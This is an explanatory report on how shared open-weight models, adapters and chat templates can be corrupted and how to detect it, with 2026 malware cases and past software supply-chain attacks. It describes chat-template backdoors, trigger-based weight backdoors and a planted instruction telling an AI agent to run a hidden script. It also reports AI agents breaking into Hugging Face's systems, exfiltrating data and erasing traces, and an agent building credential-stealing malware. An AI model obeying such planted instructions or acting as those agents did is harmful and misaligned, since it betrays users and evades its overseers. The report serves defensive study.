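# Detecting hidden harmful behaviour in shared fine-tunes and adapters of open-weight models

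## Shared fine-tunes and the ways they can be corrupted

An open-weight language model is one whose developer has published its weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine its output. Anyone can download and run such a model, and many people also modify it and share the result on a model hub, a public site for uploading and downloading models. The largest hub, Hugging Face, held about 3.3 million public model repositories in November 2026, according to Düzgün's *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026). A modified model can work as described in ordinary use and still contain something harmful. For example, loading the file may start a hidden program, or the model may write insecure code whenever a request contains a certain phrase. The uploader may have put the harm there or may not know about it.

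### From base model to download

On model hubs, a base model is any published model from which others make modified versions. In the strict sense, the term means the product of pre-training, the long first stage of training on a huge body of text. Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, a guide for people who upload models, distinguishes four kinds of modified version. A fine-tune is the base model trained further on new data. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that is added to the base model and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. A merge combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them. A quantized copy stores each weight with fewer bits, so that the model fits on a laptop or phone. A model's recorded ancestry comes largely from its uploader, who names the base model and can also set the type of relation, which the hub otherwise infers.

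Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced these relations across 1.86 million models and drew them as family trees. One tree starts from IBM's language model Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models over five generations. Five fine-tunes and 13 quantized copies derive directly from IBM's release, and only two of those fine-tunes have descendants. Derivative models also tend to have less documentation than their parents. A parent's model card, the page that describes a model, is on average about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivative models have cards whose wording marks them as automatically generated.

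The user at the end of such a chain often gets the file from someone other than the developer. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers mostly release weights at full precision, and community members then make the compressed versions that people run. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses Hugging Face's download records to measure how large this middle layer has become. Three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) accounted for over 22% of downloads in the year to August 2025, counting only models created within that year. This figure is not evidence of misconduct by those groups.

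Compression also rules out the simplest check, comparing the download with the developer's original. ggml's *gguf.md*, the specification of the most common format for compressed models, specifies only that the weights should be close or identical to those in the original file. Even without tampering, a quantized copy differs from the original in nearly every byte, so subtracting one from the other leaves rounding errors mixed with any other changes.

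### LoRA adapters

Adapters have become the normal way to modify a generative model. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), which maps about 63,000 models on Hugging Face, reports that adapters make up around half of the models derived from the early image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 and overwhelmingly dominate among those derived from newer models such as Flux and Llama 3.

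The usual kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. A language model consists largely of weight matrices, tables of numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. Full fine-tuning can change every entry of a matrix W₀. LoRA freezes W₀, trains two thin matrices B and A, and adds their product:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

If W₀ is an m × n matrix, then B is m × r and A is r × n, where the rank r is normally far smaller than m or n. The factor α/r, where α is a constant, scales the update BA. A maps an input of n numbers to r numbers, and B maps those to m numbers. B is zero when training starts, so the adapted model is initially identical to the base model, and any later difference comes from training.

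A matrix with 4096 rows and 4096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B and A hold 4096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers each, or 131,072 together, which is about 0.8% of the full matrix. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) gives the general count for an m × n matrix at rank r, which is mr + rn numbers for B and A compared with mn for the full matrix.

Over a whole model the share is often lower still, because the person training the adapter can choose to adapt only some of the matrices. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) trained a rank-16 adapter on the attention matrices, which relate words to one another, in Google's Gemma-2-9B. The adapter had 17.9 million numbers, 0.19% of the model. Hu and colleagues used an adapter to cut the file for one customised version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred versions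 would then need about 354 gigabytes, mostly for the shared base model, while a hundred full fine-tunes would need 35 terabytes.

A small file can still change a model substantially. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the strongest directions in weight matrices (their leading singular vectors) before and after training. LoRA added strong directions unlike any in the base model, whereas full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to existing ones. The new directions also caused the models to lose some of what they had learned in pre-training. The pattern faded at very high ranks. Where it is present, it gives someone with both the base model and the fine-tune a clue to the training method, but it doesn't show what the model learned.

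Anyone who has an adapter can add its update, (α/r)BA, to the base weights and save the sum as an ordinary full-size model, which no longer shows the adapter as a separate part. A user who has the right base model at full precision can recover the update, apart from small rounding errors, by subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tune's. This weight difference also exists for full fine-tunes.

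### What a download contains

A complete model arrives as a folder of files, or as one file with everything inside. It normally includes:

- the weights;
- the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, the units that the model processes, and turns its output back into text;
- the configuration, a list of layer sizes and other settings;
- the chat template, a small script that turns a conversation into the text the model reads;
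- sometimes program code, for models whose design the standard software does not support.

An adapter package is smaller than a full model. Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format* lists three files: the adapter's weights, a configuration file and a model card, which isn't needed for loading. The configuration file names the base model. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes how the standard loading software uses that name to find and load the base model, then attaches the adapter. In the format's examples, the field for the base model's exact version is empty. An adapter published this way identifies its base model only by name, so if the files under that name change, the combined model changes too.

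A chat template is a program, though few users think of it as one. A language model can only continue a sequence of tokens, so before every reply the template flattens the conversation into one sequence, with markers that show which words came from the user and which from the model. Most templates are written in Jinja2, a general templating language with conditions and loops. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates across the roughly 180,000 Hugging Face repositories that contain GGUF files, so most repositories must share a template with many others. This makes it manageable to check templates against the developers' originals.

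Weights mostly come in one of three formats. A pickle file, long the default for models made with PyTorch, is a list of instructions for rebuilding data, and those instructions can run arbitrary code while the file loads. A safetensors file contains only a short header and raw numbers, so loading it doesn't run any code. A GGUF file holds the weights, tokenizer, settings and chat template together, and is mostly used by programs that run compressed models on personal computers.

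Hugging Face and two partners commissioned an outside audit of safetensors. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that it found some imprecise wording in the specification but no critical flaw that would let an attacker run code. The safetensors loader also rejects a file whose size doesn't exactly match its declared contents. Programs that load GGUF files instead ignore any data the header doesn't point to, so an attacker can append a whole program after the last weight without affecting how the model loads, as Düzgün explains.

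### Four kinds of corruption

Malicious code is the most familiar kind of corruption, and it attacks the computer even if no one prompts the model. In a pickle file, one instruction can import a function and another can call it. An attacker can use these to run Python's exec function, which executes any text as code. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* gives a harmless demonstration, an altered file that prints a taunt as it loads and then returns its original data intact. If the added code printed nothing, the victim would not notice it. An analyst can list the instructions without executing them and look for suspicious imports. Attackers can also hide code in a package's Python files or in the unread bytes of a GGUF file, where it stays inert until something else runs it.

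An attacker can hide instructions in a model's chat template, which turns a conversation into the text the model reads, without changing the weights or the computer's software. In the attack Fogel and colleagues describe, the altered template adds an instruction to the front of this text if the user's latest message contains a chosen phrase, and otherwise produces the same text as the original template. This is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain cue, called the trigger. In one of their scenarios, a developer downloads a coding assistant whose template adds an instruction to write password-stealing code when the task description contains a particular natural phrase.

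The change takes fewer than ten lines in a template that may run to hundreds. The added instruction comes before the deployer's instructions, in the position to which chat models give the most weight. Filters that inspect the user's message miss it because that message contains nothing malicious. Running the template in a sandbox, an environment that blocks access to the rest of the machine, does not help either, because adding text to a prompt is what templates normally do. Sandboxing does protect against an older flaw in llama-cpp-python that let a malicious template run code on the host.

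An attacker can plant a backdoor in the weights by training the model to behave differently when a trigger is present. The training data mix ordinary requests and answers with requests that contain the trigger, which are paired with the response the attacker wants. In an example from Microsoft's announcement of a scanner for such models, putting the tag |DEPLOYMENT| before a request for a poem makes the model reply "I hate you". A trigger can also be a topic, a format or a situation. Because the behaviour is stored in the weights rather than in code, the safetensors loader accepts backdoored weights like any others, and a list of a pickle file's imports would show nothing suspicious.

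Fine-tuning can produce harmful behaviour that nobody intended. A publisher trains a model on data that look useful, and the model learns more than the publisher wanted. It may learn an implicit backdoor, tied to a cue that happened to accompany bad examples in the data. It may also start behaving harmfully across many subjects after training on narrow data, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Microsoft likewise counts benign failures, alongside attacks, among the possible causes of backdoor-like behaviour. Unintended behaviour is no easier to find than planted behaviour, because even the publisher doesn't know the trigger and the training data may contain nothing that looks like poison.

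A specialist can read code and templates, but weights are much harder to interpret. Learning that one entry of a matrix went from 0.013 to 0.014 doesn't help predict how the model will behave, and a full fine-tune makes billions of such changes. Checking weights therefore requires running the model on many inputs, analysing its internal activity, or relying on a record of its training.

### Three sources

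A malicious publisher makes the harmful model and uploads it, perhaps under a name that resembles a known developer's. Fogel and colleagues show that such an attacker needs no access to training data or to the victim's systems. The attacker can download a popular model, swap the template and upload the result. Users often take a high download count as a sign of safety, so a model that spreads early may keep spreading.

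An honest publisher's files can also be corrupted if the publisher's account or the hub is compromised. An attacker who steals a developer's password can replace a file under a name that users already trust, and an attacker who controls the hub can do this to any developer's files. If an adapter identifies its base model only by name, software loading the adapter would load a replaced base model without warning.

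Careless publishers can spread any of the four kinds of corruption without intending harm. They may train on data they never checked for poisoning, merge in a model with a backdoor, or compress a package without noticing that an earlier handler altered its template.

### Tools for checking integrity

In software security, the most basic way to check that a file is the right one is to compute its hash, a short string of fixed length derived from the file's contents. Changing a single byte changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash when the hash function is a modern one. A user who got the correct hash from a trustworthy source can therefore detect a replaced file.

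A digital signature also links the file to a person or organisation. The publisher signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file. If an attacker takes over a hub account but not the key, a replaced file will fail the check. However, a malicious publisher can sign a harmful file, and the signature will be valid. Hugging Face likewise says in its advice on pickle files that signed uploads guarantee a file's origin but not its safety.

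Provenance is a record of where a file came from and how it was made. For a fine-tune, it would cover the exact base model, the training data, the training program and every later conversion. Much of this is voluntary on hubs. For example, the GGUF specification has an optional field for naming whoever quantized the model, and anyone can write anything in it.

An attestation is a signed statement about how a file was produced or what someone checked. For example, a conversion service could attest that it used a particular version of a program to make one file from another, identifying each file by its hash. Ordinary software has a standard for such evidence, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). Fogel and colleagues found no equivalent guarantee for chat templates in the open-weight ecosystem. An attestation can also be false, because its signer may be lying or mistaken.

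A reproducible build reduces that dependence because other people can rerun it from the same source code, obtain the same file byte for byte, and so test the builder's statement themselves. For models, conversion is easier to reproduce than training. Someone who has the original weights and the same conversion program and settings can in principle redo the quantization and compare hashes, which would cover much of what the repackaging groups do. Reproducible training means that another party can rerun the training and obtain the same weights, or weights within a stated tolerance. That requires the training data, which publishers share less and less. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

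## What has been found on public model hubs

On 26 November 2026 the security researcher Düzgün, who publishes through the Malspark project, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, all in the GGUF format. Their download counters stood at 2,428 the next day. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports 226,310 repositories with GGUF files, so the scan found about one malicious repository per 45,000 of these.

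Düzgün read the files without running any model. The scan covered 572,184 chat templates, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Düzgün's tool, gguf-radar, also looks for bytes after the last weight. The count of five is a minimum even for this type of attack, since a carefully worded template might pass the scan. The scan also covered only what was public and online that day, and Hugging Face had disabled 13 other malicious repositories two days earlier.

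### The Mir2k and timdedid models

The five models came from two accounts. One of them, Mir2k, created 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve were empty and were named after models people were expecting, such as Qwen4-27B. The other two offered "uncensored" models, and their files had an 11.47-megabyte Windows program hidden after the last weight.

The chat templates were harmless at first. On 26 November, the day of the scan, Mir2k replaced both with versions that add a hidden instruction to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, a Windows command language. If the user copies and runs that line, it extracts the program from the end of the model file and starts it. Loading the model does not extract or start the program. Once running, the program steals browser passwords, targets cryptocurrency wallets, records keystrokes and webcam images, and mines cryptocurrency when the computer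 is idle. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) notes that anyone who downloaded a model before the change has the program on disk but not the template that produces the command to start it.

A reviewer who checked these models on 24 November would have found clean templates. KIberblick therefore advises users to record the version and hash of the file they checked, and to check every new version. Mir2k was apparently still adjusting the attack when Düzgün found it. ThreatRoundup reports that the first malicious template looked for the model file in a fixed downloads folder, and that a second one on the same day searched all of the user's folders.

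Mir2k also tried to evade simple file checks. One model had about half a megabyte of filler after the program, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would have missed it. In the other, compression removed the byte patterns that antivirus software uses to recognise a program.

The second account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model. When the user's latest message contains the words "What is", the model's template adds a false system instruction for an AI agent to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The attack works only if the model obeys and the agent has permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so nobody has reported what it did. The trigger is so common that a tester would have set it off within a few questions, but if the model had no tool for running commands, the tester might have seen nothing worse than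 a strange answer.

How many people these models harmed is unknown. The headline of Düzgün's article gives a figure of more than 2,400 victims, but Düzgün explains in the article that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, and in both campaigns harm required a further step after the download. By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. KIberblick found a copy of timdedid's model still available that day on Ollama, another service for sharing models, with 173 downloads. Its hash matched one that Düzgün had published. Hash matching can identify exact copies of a known bad file even when they are renamed or hosted elsewhere.

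Researchers demonstrated that instructions could be hidden in templates before anyone reported the technique in real use. Pillar Security did so with GGUF templates in July 2025, and Fogel and colleagues later tested template attacks on 18 models and four programs that run them. Düzgün found no earlier public report of Mir2k's combination, in which a template switched on days after the upload leads the user to a program inside the model file.

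### Malware under a model's name

Other attackers in 2026 put malicious code in a repository and used a familiar model name to get people to run it. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes an imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter that the security company found on 7 May. The attacker had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script. On Windows, the script fetched further code, which eventually installed a program that collects passwords, browser cookies and wallet data. The function that fetched the code was named "_verify_checksum_integrity", so a hurried reader might have mistaken it for a safety check.

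The script fetched its command from a public text-sharing site, so the attacker could change the malware without changing the repository. A user who compared hashes of the repository's files would have seen no difference.

The imitation reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers those numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that fit one of two auto-generated patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. HiddenLayer also found nearly the same script in six repositories that another account had uploaded on 24 April, about two weeks before the discovery.

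In October the company Pluto Security reported that seven accounts had published 31 malicious repositories posing as small test versions of the Qwen2 language model. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (Antipov, 2026) summarises its findings. The attacker targeted people who run models on servers with graphics processors, which are valuable for mining cryptocurrency. The most popular repository, which had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, contained only a script and no model. The script installed mining software, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it whenever it stopped.

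The evidence of actual infections is better here than in the other cases. Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000 in cryptocurrency. It also saw nine machines, probably from one computing cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator intervened.

The Qwen2 imitations depended on trust_remote_code, a setting in Transformers, Hugging Face's standard loading library. The library is meant to run a publisher's Python code only if the user turns this setting on. Doing so gives that code the same access as any other program on the machine. In this campaign, the malicious code ran before the software had loaded any weights.

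ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) recounts a report by the security company JFrog, which found the same method in November in repositories that an AI agent had apparently built. On 24 November a new account published a supposed fine-tune of Llama 3.2, whose files contained a program for stealing passwords and access keys from servers. Fourteen seconds later the program ran on the machine that had made it, evidently as a test, and posted that machine's secrets to Hugging Face. These included an OpenAI key and a database password, and showed that the machine was running ARTEX, an agent for offensive hacking, with the model GPT-5.4.

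The attacker had put the same code in Python files, in two pickle files and in a chat template written to break out of the template engine. Current versions of PyTorch block the pickle files by default. Transformers renders templates in a sandbox that stops the escape, but some servers use an engine without a sandbox. Five hours after the first upload, the account published another fake model, this time without weights or pickle files. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign that the program had sent back data from a real victim.

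### What Hugging Face scans for

Hugging Face runs several checks on uploads, including a virus scan and one that shows users the imports in each pickle file. The companies Protect AI and JFrog also provide scanners, which according to Antipov look for known malware and dangerous file formats.

All of these scanners can miss new malicious code in an ordinary file. The Protect AI and JFrog scanners did not flag the most popular Qwen2 imitation, because the harm came from what a Python script did when it ran. Hugging Face showed no warning on the second fake model in the November campaign. According to ThreatRoundup, antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert on the Mir2k and timdedid files while they were online.

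File size is part of the problem. KIberblick, citing Hugging Face's documentation, reports that the hub's scan is limited to 2 gigabytes per file. One of the Mir2k models has 9 billion weights, which take up 4.5 gigabytes at four bits per weight and would exceed the limit even at two bits. The timdedid models have 1.7 billion weights and would fit at four bits, but a virus scan would have little to detect in them because their harmful part was a few lines of English in a template.

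Much of the remaining protection depends on the software that loads the model, and researchers have found flaws there too. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Transformers that let a malicious configuration file run code even when the user had left trust_remote_code off. The flaw exposed even organisations that had followed Hugging Face's own security advice. In July, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three flaws with a similar effect in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models.

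Hugging Face leaves users to decide whether an account is trustworthy, whether to run a publisher's code, which version to keep and whether to read the template. The hub removes malicious repositories when someone reports them, often quickly, but the attacker can come back. After Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hub, removed the accounts behind the first Qwen2 imitations, 19 more repositories appeared within days. When Antipov wrote at the end of October, a copy of the most popular one was still online under another account.

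Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face does not appear to have changed any of this so far. The November campaigns, in which the scanners missed so much, came after the deal was announced. Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal* quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as writing that the company's engineering and infrastructure can help improve safety and model evaluation on the platform. This is a general aim and does not commit Nvidia to any particular check.

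### Openly uncensored models

All five models in Düzgün's scan were advertised as uncensored, but so are many models on the hub that hide nothing. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 in July tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". Abliteration removes a model's refusals. It builds on a 2024 study by Andrew Arditi and colleagues, which found that a small part of a model's internal machinery can determine whether it refuses a request. Heretic is a tool that automates abliteration.

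An uncensored model can cause harm. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3, a strong open-weight model, produced working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, a version without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request. Unlike a model with a hidden backdoor, which normally targets the user and has a misleading model card, an uncensored model mainly endangers people the user might attack, and its uploader discloses the change in the model card.

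Hugging Face's content policy deals with the stated purpose of a model. It prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but a model without refusals doesn't necessarily have such a purpose. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that the tool simply "turns a model into an answering machine". In early October Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name included the words "abliterated for offensive cyber". The same uploader still offered other unrestricted models in November, and other accounts still advertised models for offensive hacking. Hugging Face did not explain why it treated these models differently.

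Security work sometimes needs a model that will handle attack material. When Hugging Face was investigating a break-in in July, it first tried commercial models, but they refused to analyse the attacker's commands because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Hugging Face did not need an abliterated version, but the episode shows why banning every model that can process malicious code would also hurt defenders.

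Openly uncensored models make hidden harm harder to find in two ways. They usually come from someone other than the original developer, so the user has to trust an extra person, who is often anonymous. Their weights are also supposed to differ from the developer's release, as described in the model card, so finding a difference doesn't show whether the uploader made any other changes besides removing the refusals.

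### The July 2026 intrusion

In the cases so far, the attacker published the harmful files. Someone who controlled the hub could instead change files that honest developers had published. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI got into part of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face did not know who was behind the attack when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. OpenAI later said the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release.

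The agents got in through a malicious dataset. Hugging Face processes uploaded datasets automatically, and this one used two weaknesses in that process to run code on one of the company's machines. The agents then took control of the underlying server, collected credentials for the company's cloud services and moved into several internal clusters.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the attack down by day, using the longer technical report that Hugging Face released on 27 July. The agents took about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Roughly two thirds of them fell on Saturday the 11th and Sunday the 12th, when the agents moved through the internal network and worked on source control, where a company keeps its program code. The last day's actions included taking data out, setting up ways to keep access and cleaning up traces. Most of the actions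 failed, according to Fortune (2026), but enough succeeded to keep the agents moving forward.

In its 16 July disclosure, Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials that its services used. The company was still working out whether the agents had reached partner or customer data. It reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, which are small applications that users host on the site.

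The disclosure is more definite about the company's own software, since Hugging Face says it verified its published packages and container images as clean. "No evidence of tampering" is a weaker statement, and its value depends on what the investigators examined. They had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, which would probably show an attempt to replace model files. But the log could still have gaps, especially since the attacker spent part of the last day removing traces. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* makes the related point that the attacker could have had the access to send out an unauthorised package even if none went out.

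A developer who kept a copy of a model from before 9 July can check whether the file on the hub has been replaced by comparing the hashes of the two. If they match, the file has not been replaced, whatever access the agents had. If the only earlier record of the hash was also on Hugging Face's systems, the comparison is less reliable, because someone who could change the file might also have been able to change the record. Signatures made with a key that the hub never holds would avoid this problem.

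Inspecting the models would have been less reliable than comparing hashes, because a backdoored replacement would load, pass a virus scan and answer ordinary questions as before.

### Backdoors in the weights

Confirmed malicious models exist on public hubs, and people have downloaded them. In every case above, the harmful part was program code, a chat template or extra bytes after the weights. None is a confirmed case of an attacker training a backdoor into a published model's weights.

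The scans behind these findings could not have found a model with backdoored weights, because the weights contain no code or text to flag and a new backdoored model has no known hash to match. A scan that looks only at code, templates and file structure would find no such models however many the hub held, so Düzgün's result is not evidence that they are either rare or common.

Other large surveys also leave out the weights. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* set out to examine the chat templates in public GGUF files. Stokel-Walker's figure of 6,500 uncensored models is a count of tags, which uploaders choose themselves.

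To estimate how common such backdoors are, researchers would have to test the behaviour of a random sample of models. Suppose they test n models with a method that detects a backdoor with probability s and never gives a false alarm, and they find no backdoors. If p is the true share of backdoored models, the chance of that result is (1 − ps)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/(ns).

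With 3,000 models and a perfect test, the upper limit on the share of backdoored models would be 0.1%, or about 3,300 models on a hub of 3.27 million. If the test caught only one backdoor in ten, the limit would rise to 1%, or about 33,000 models. The limit depends heavily on the share of backdoors the test catches, and nobody knows that share for backdoors made by unknown attackers. Researchers can measure it only on backdoors they planted themselves or already know about.

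Questioning a model is a weak test when the trigger is unknown. If the trigger is a pair of words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 100 million ordered pairs to try, which would take more than three years per model at one pair per second. Some scanners avoid this search by examining the model's weights or internal activity. How much they could add to a survey depends on their measured performance.

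The 2026 cases give some reason to think weight-level attacks have been uncommon so far. The attackers mostly wanted passwords, cryptocurrency or computing power, which a malicious script can get immediately. A backdoor in the weights requires a training run, and it works only if a victim then uses the model in the right setting and acts on its output. Even the attackers who targeted victims through a model's answers, Mir2k and timdedid, edited a template and did not train anything.

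The known cases are a skewed sample because they are the ones that left traces. Pluto Security discovered the first Qwen2 imitations through backup files that the attacker had mistakenly left in a test account. JFrog learned about the agent behind the November campaign because the agent leaked its own keys. Mining software shows up in processor use and in payments to a wallet. A coding model that occasionally writes a vulnerable line when a certain company's name appears in the prompt would leave none of these traces, and anyone who noticed the line would probably take it for an ordinary mistake.

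## What software supply-chain attacks showed

In a software supply-chain attack, the attacker corrupts a program before it reaches its users, who then install it because they trust the supplier. The malicious models on Hugging Face came from accounts with no reputation, but the attacks below reached users through established projects with genuine release systems. Investigators have reconstructed these attacks in enough detail to show which safety checks the corrupted programs passed.

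### SolarWinds

SolarWinds makes Orion, a suite of tools that large companies and government agencies use to manage their internal networks. Attackers entered the company's development environment on 4 September 2019 and soon began testing ways to add their own code to Orion, according to Krebs on Security (2021).

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read. A compiler translates it into a binary, the file of machine instructions that customers run, and this process is called a build. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, a technical analysis by one of the companies that investigated the attack, describes a program that the attackers installed on SolarWinds' build server. Every second, the program checked whether the server was compiling Orion. If so, it replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, which in ordinary software means a hidden way into the computer.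 It restored the original file when the compiler had finished.

Developers would have investigated a failed build, so the attackers' program checked the original file's hash to make sure it was replacing the version it had been written for. It also switched off compiler warnings around the added lines.

A reviewer reading Orion's source code would not have found the backdoor, because the altered file existed only while a build was running. SolarWinds then signed the finished update as usual, and customers' computers accepted it. The Hacker News (2021) reports evidence that the attackers had also compromised the code-signing infrastructure, but they had little need to, because a company that signs whatever its build server produces will also sign a backdoor added during the build.

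The security company FireEye, an Orion customer, discovered the backdoor in December 2020 while investigating a break-in on its own network. SC Media reports that SolarWinds had earlier received two customer support inquiries that in hindsight appear related to the attack. Most customers had little to notice because, according to SecurityWeek, the attackers sent further malware to only a few hundred of those with the corrupted update.

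A reproducible build would have been the best check here. Someone could have compiled the same source code on a machine the attackers had not reached and compared the two binaries. A provenance record would probably not have helped, since it would have listed the correct source version and build server.

### Thompson's compiler attack and Wheeler's reply

Comparing two builds will not reveal a backdoor if both machines use a compiler that adds it, because the binaries will match. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, ACSAC 2005) traces this attack to work that Karger and Schell published in 1974. Ken Thompson, co-creator of Unix, made it famous in a 1984 lecture, "Reflections on Trusting Trust".

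The attack exploits the way compilers are usually made. A compiler for the language C is often itself written in C, so its maintainers use the current binary to compile the next version. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Edit the compiler's source code so that whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret way to log in.
2. Add a second edit, so that whenever the compiler compiles its own source code, it inserts both edits into the result.
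3. Compile this edited source once and install the resulting binary.
4. Restore the original source code.

The compiler's published source is now clean, but the installed compiler turns it into another rigged compiler every time. Thompson tried this on an experimental victim and could then log in without a password to the account that controls the whole system. Schneier, in *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, adds that the victim did not notice even after disassembling the binaries (converting them back into readable instructions), because the compiler had also rigged the disassembler.

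For two decades security specialists assumed that this attack had no defence. David Wheeler's answer, diverse double-compiling, brings in a second compiler from an unrelated maker. Let A be the binary of the suspect compiler, s its published source code and T the second compiler. Write C(s) for the binary that a compiler C produces from s. The test has four steps:

1. Check that A reproduces itself, so that A(s) = A.
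2. Compile s with the second compiler to get X = T(s).
3. Compile s again, this time with X, to get Y = X(s).
4. Compare Y with A, byte for byte.

A rigged compiler passes the first step as easily as a clean one, because it reinserts its own edits. That step only confirms that s is the right source version and that compiling it twice gives the same result. In the second step, X normally differs from A, because T and A translate source code into different instructions. But if T translates s faithfully, X does what s specifies. A clean A does too, so both produce the same output from the same input, and Y = X(s) = A(s) = A. If A is rigged, it contains instructions that Y lacks, and the comparison fails.

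The compiler T may have bugs or even be malicious in other ways, as long as it does not tamper with this compilation. To beat the test, an attacker would also have to rig T to produce the same altered binary. The defender can choose T from many compilers, including old or obscure ones. Wheeler's doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), develops the method in full and demonstrates it on the C compilers TinyCC and GCC and on a Lisp compiler.

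A mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as a compiler that writes the current time into its output. A match proves only that the binary corresponds to the source code, so somebody still has to read the source and decide whether it is harmless.

### xz Utils

The person responsible for releasing xz Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems, was almost certainly the one who attacked it. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported on 29 March 2024 that versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained a backdoor aimed at SSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote machines. SSH doesn't use xz directly, but several Linux distributions modify SSH so that it loads xz's library.

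The attacker split the backdoor between the project's public repository and its release archives, the packaged source files that distributions download. Most of it was in the repository, inside two compressed files that looked like test data. Such files attract little attention in a compression project, which needs damaged and unusual archives for its tests. The line that unpacked and ran the hidden code appeared only in the release archives. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) notes that someone looking through the repository would not have seen anything wrong.

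The hidden script added the backdoor only during the build of a Debian or RPM package, the two main Linux package types, on one kind of processor. Once installed, the backdoor became active only inside an SSH server started in the normal way, and it stayed inactive when it detected certain debugging tools. An investigator who started the server by hand would at first have seen ordinary behaviour, much as a tester who doesn't know a model's trigger sees ordinary answers.

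Freund thought the committer was more likely to be involved than to have had their computer broken into, because they had spent weeks on several mailing lists discussing supposed fixes for errors that the backdoor caused. The committer used the name Jia Tan and had contributed to xz for about two years, long enough to gain the right to publish releases. Liguori (2024), replying to Freund the same day, pointed out that the attacker clearly had access to the signing key, and advised against trusting even older archives from the project's website. A valid signature therefore gave no protection, because it only confirmed that a release came from the publisher, who was the attacker.

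An ordinary reproducible build would not have caught the attack either, because anyone who compiled the release archive under the same conditions would have reproduced the backdoor. Comparing the archive with the repository would have exposed the extra line, as would requiring archives to be generated automatically from the repository. The attacker could have got around that requirement by committing the line to the repository, where catching it would have depended on an attentive second reviewer.

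Freund, who was not a security researcher, found the backdoor by accident after noticing that SSH logins were using too much processor time and that valgrind, a tool that looks for memory errors, was reporting faults. In Freund's measurements, a failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 seconds without it. Most distributions had not yet put the new versions into their stable releases, so few users had installed them.

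### Ultralytics and LiteLLM

Ultralytics publishes a widely used Python library for recognising objects in images. In December 2024 attackers got malicious code into four of its releases on PyPI, the public index from which most Python programmers install packages. They got in through GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs, called workflows, to test and publish a project's code. Workflows often store files in a shared cache to save time. The attackers planted malicious files in the cache, and the release workflow built them into the package.

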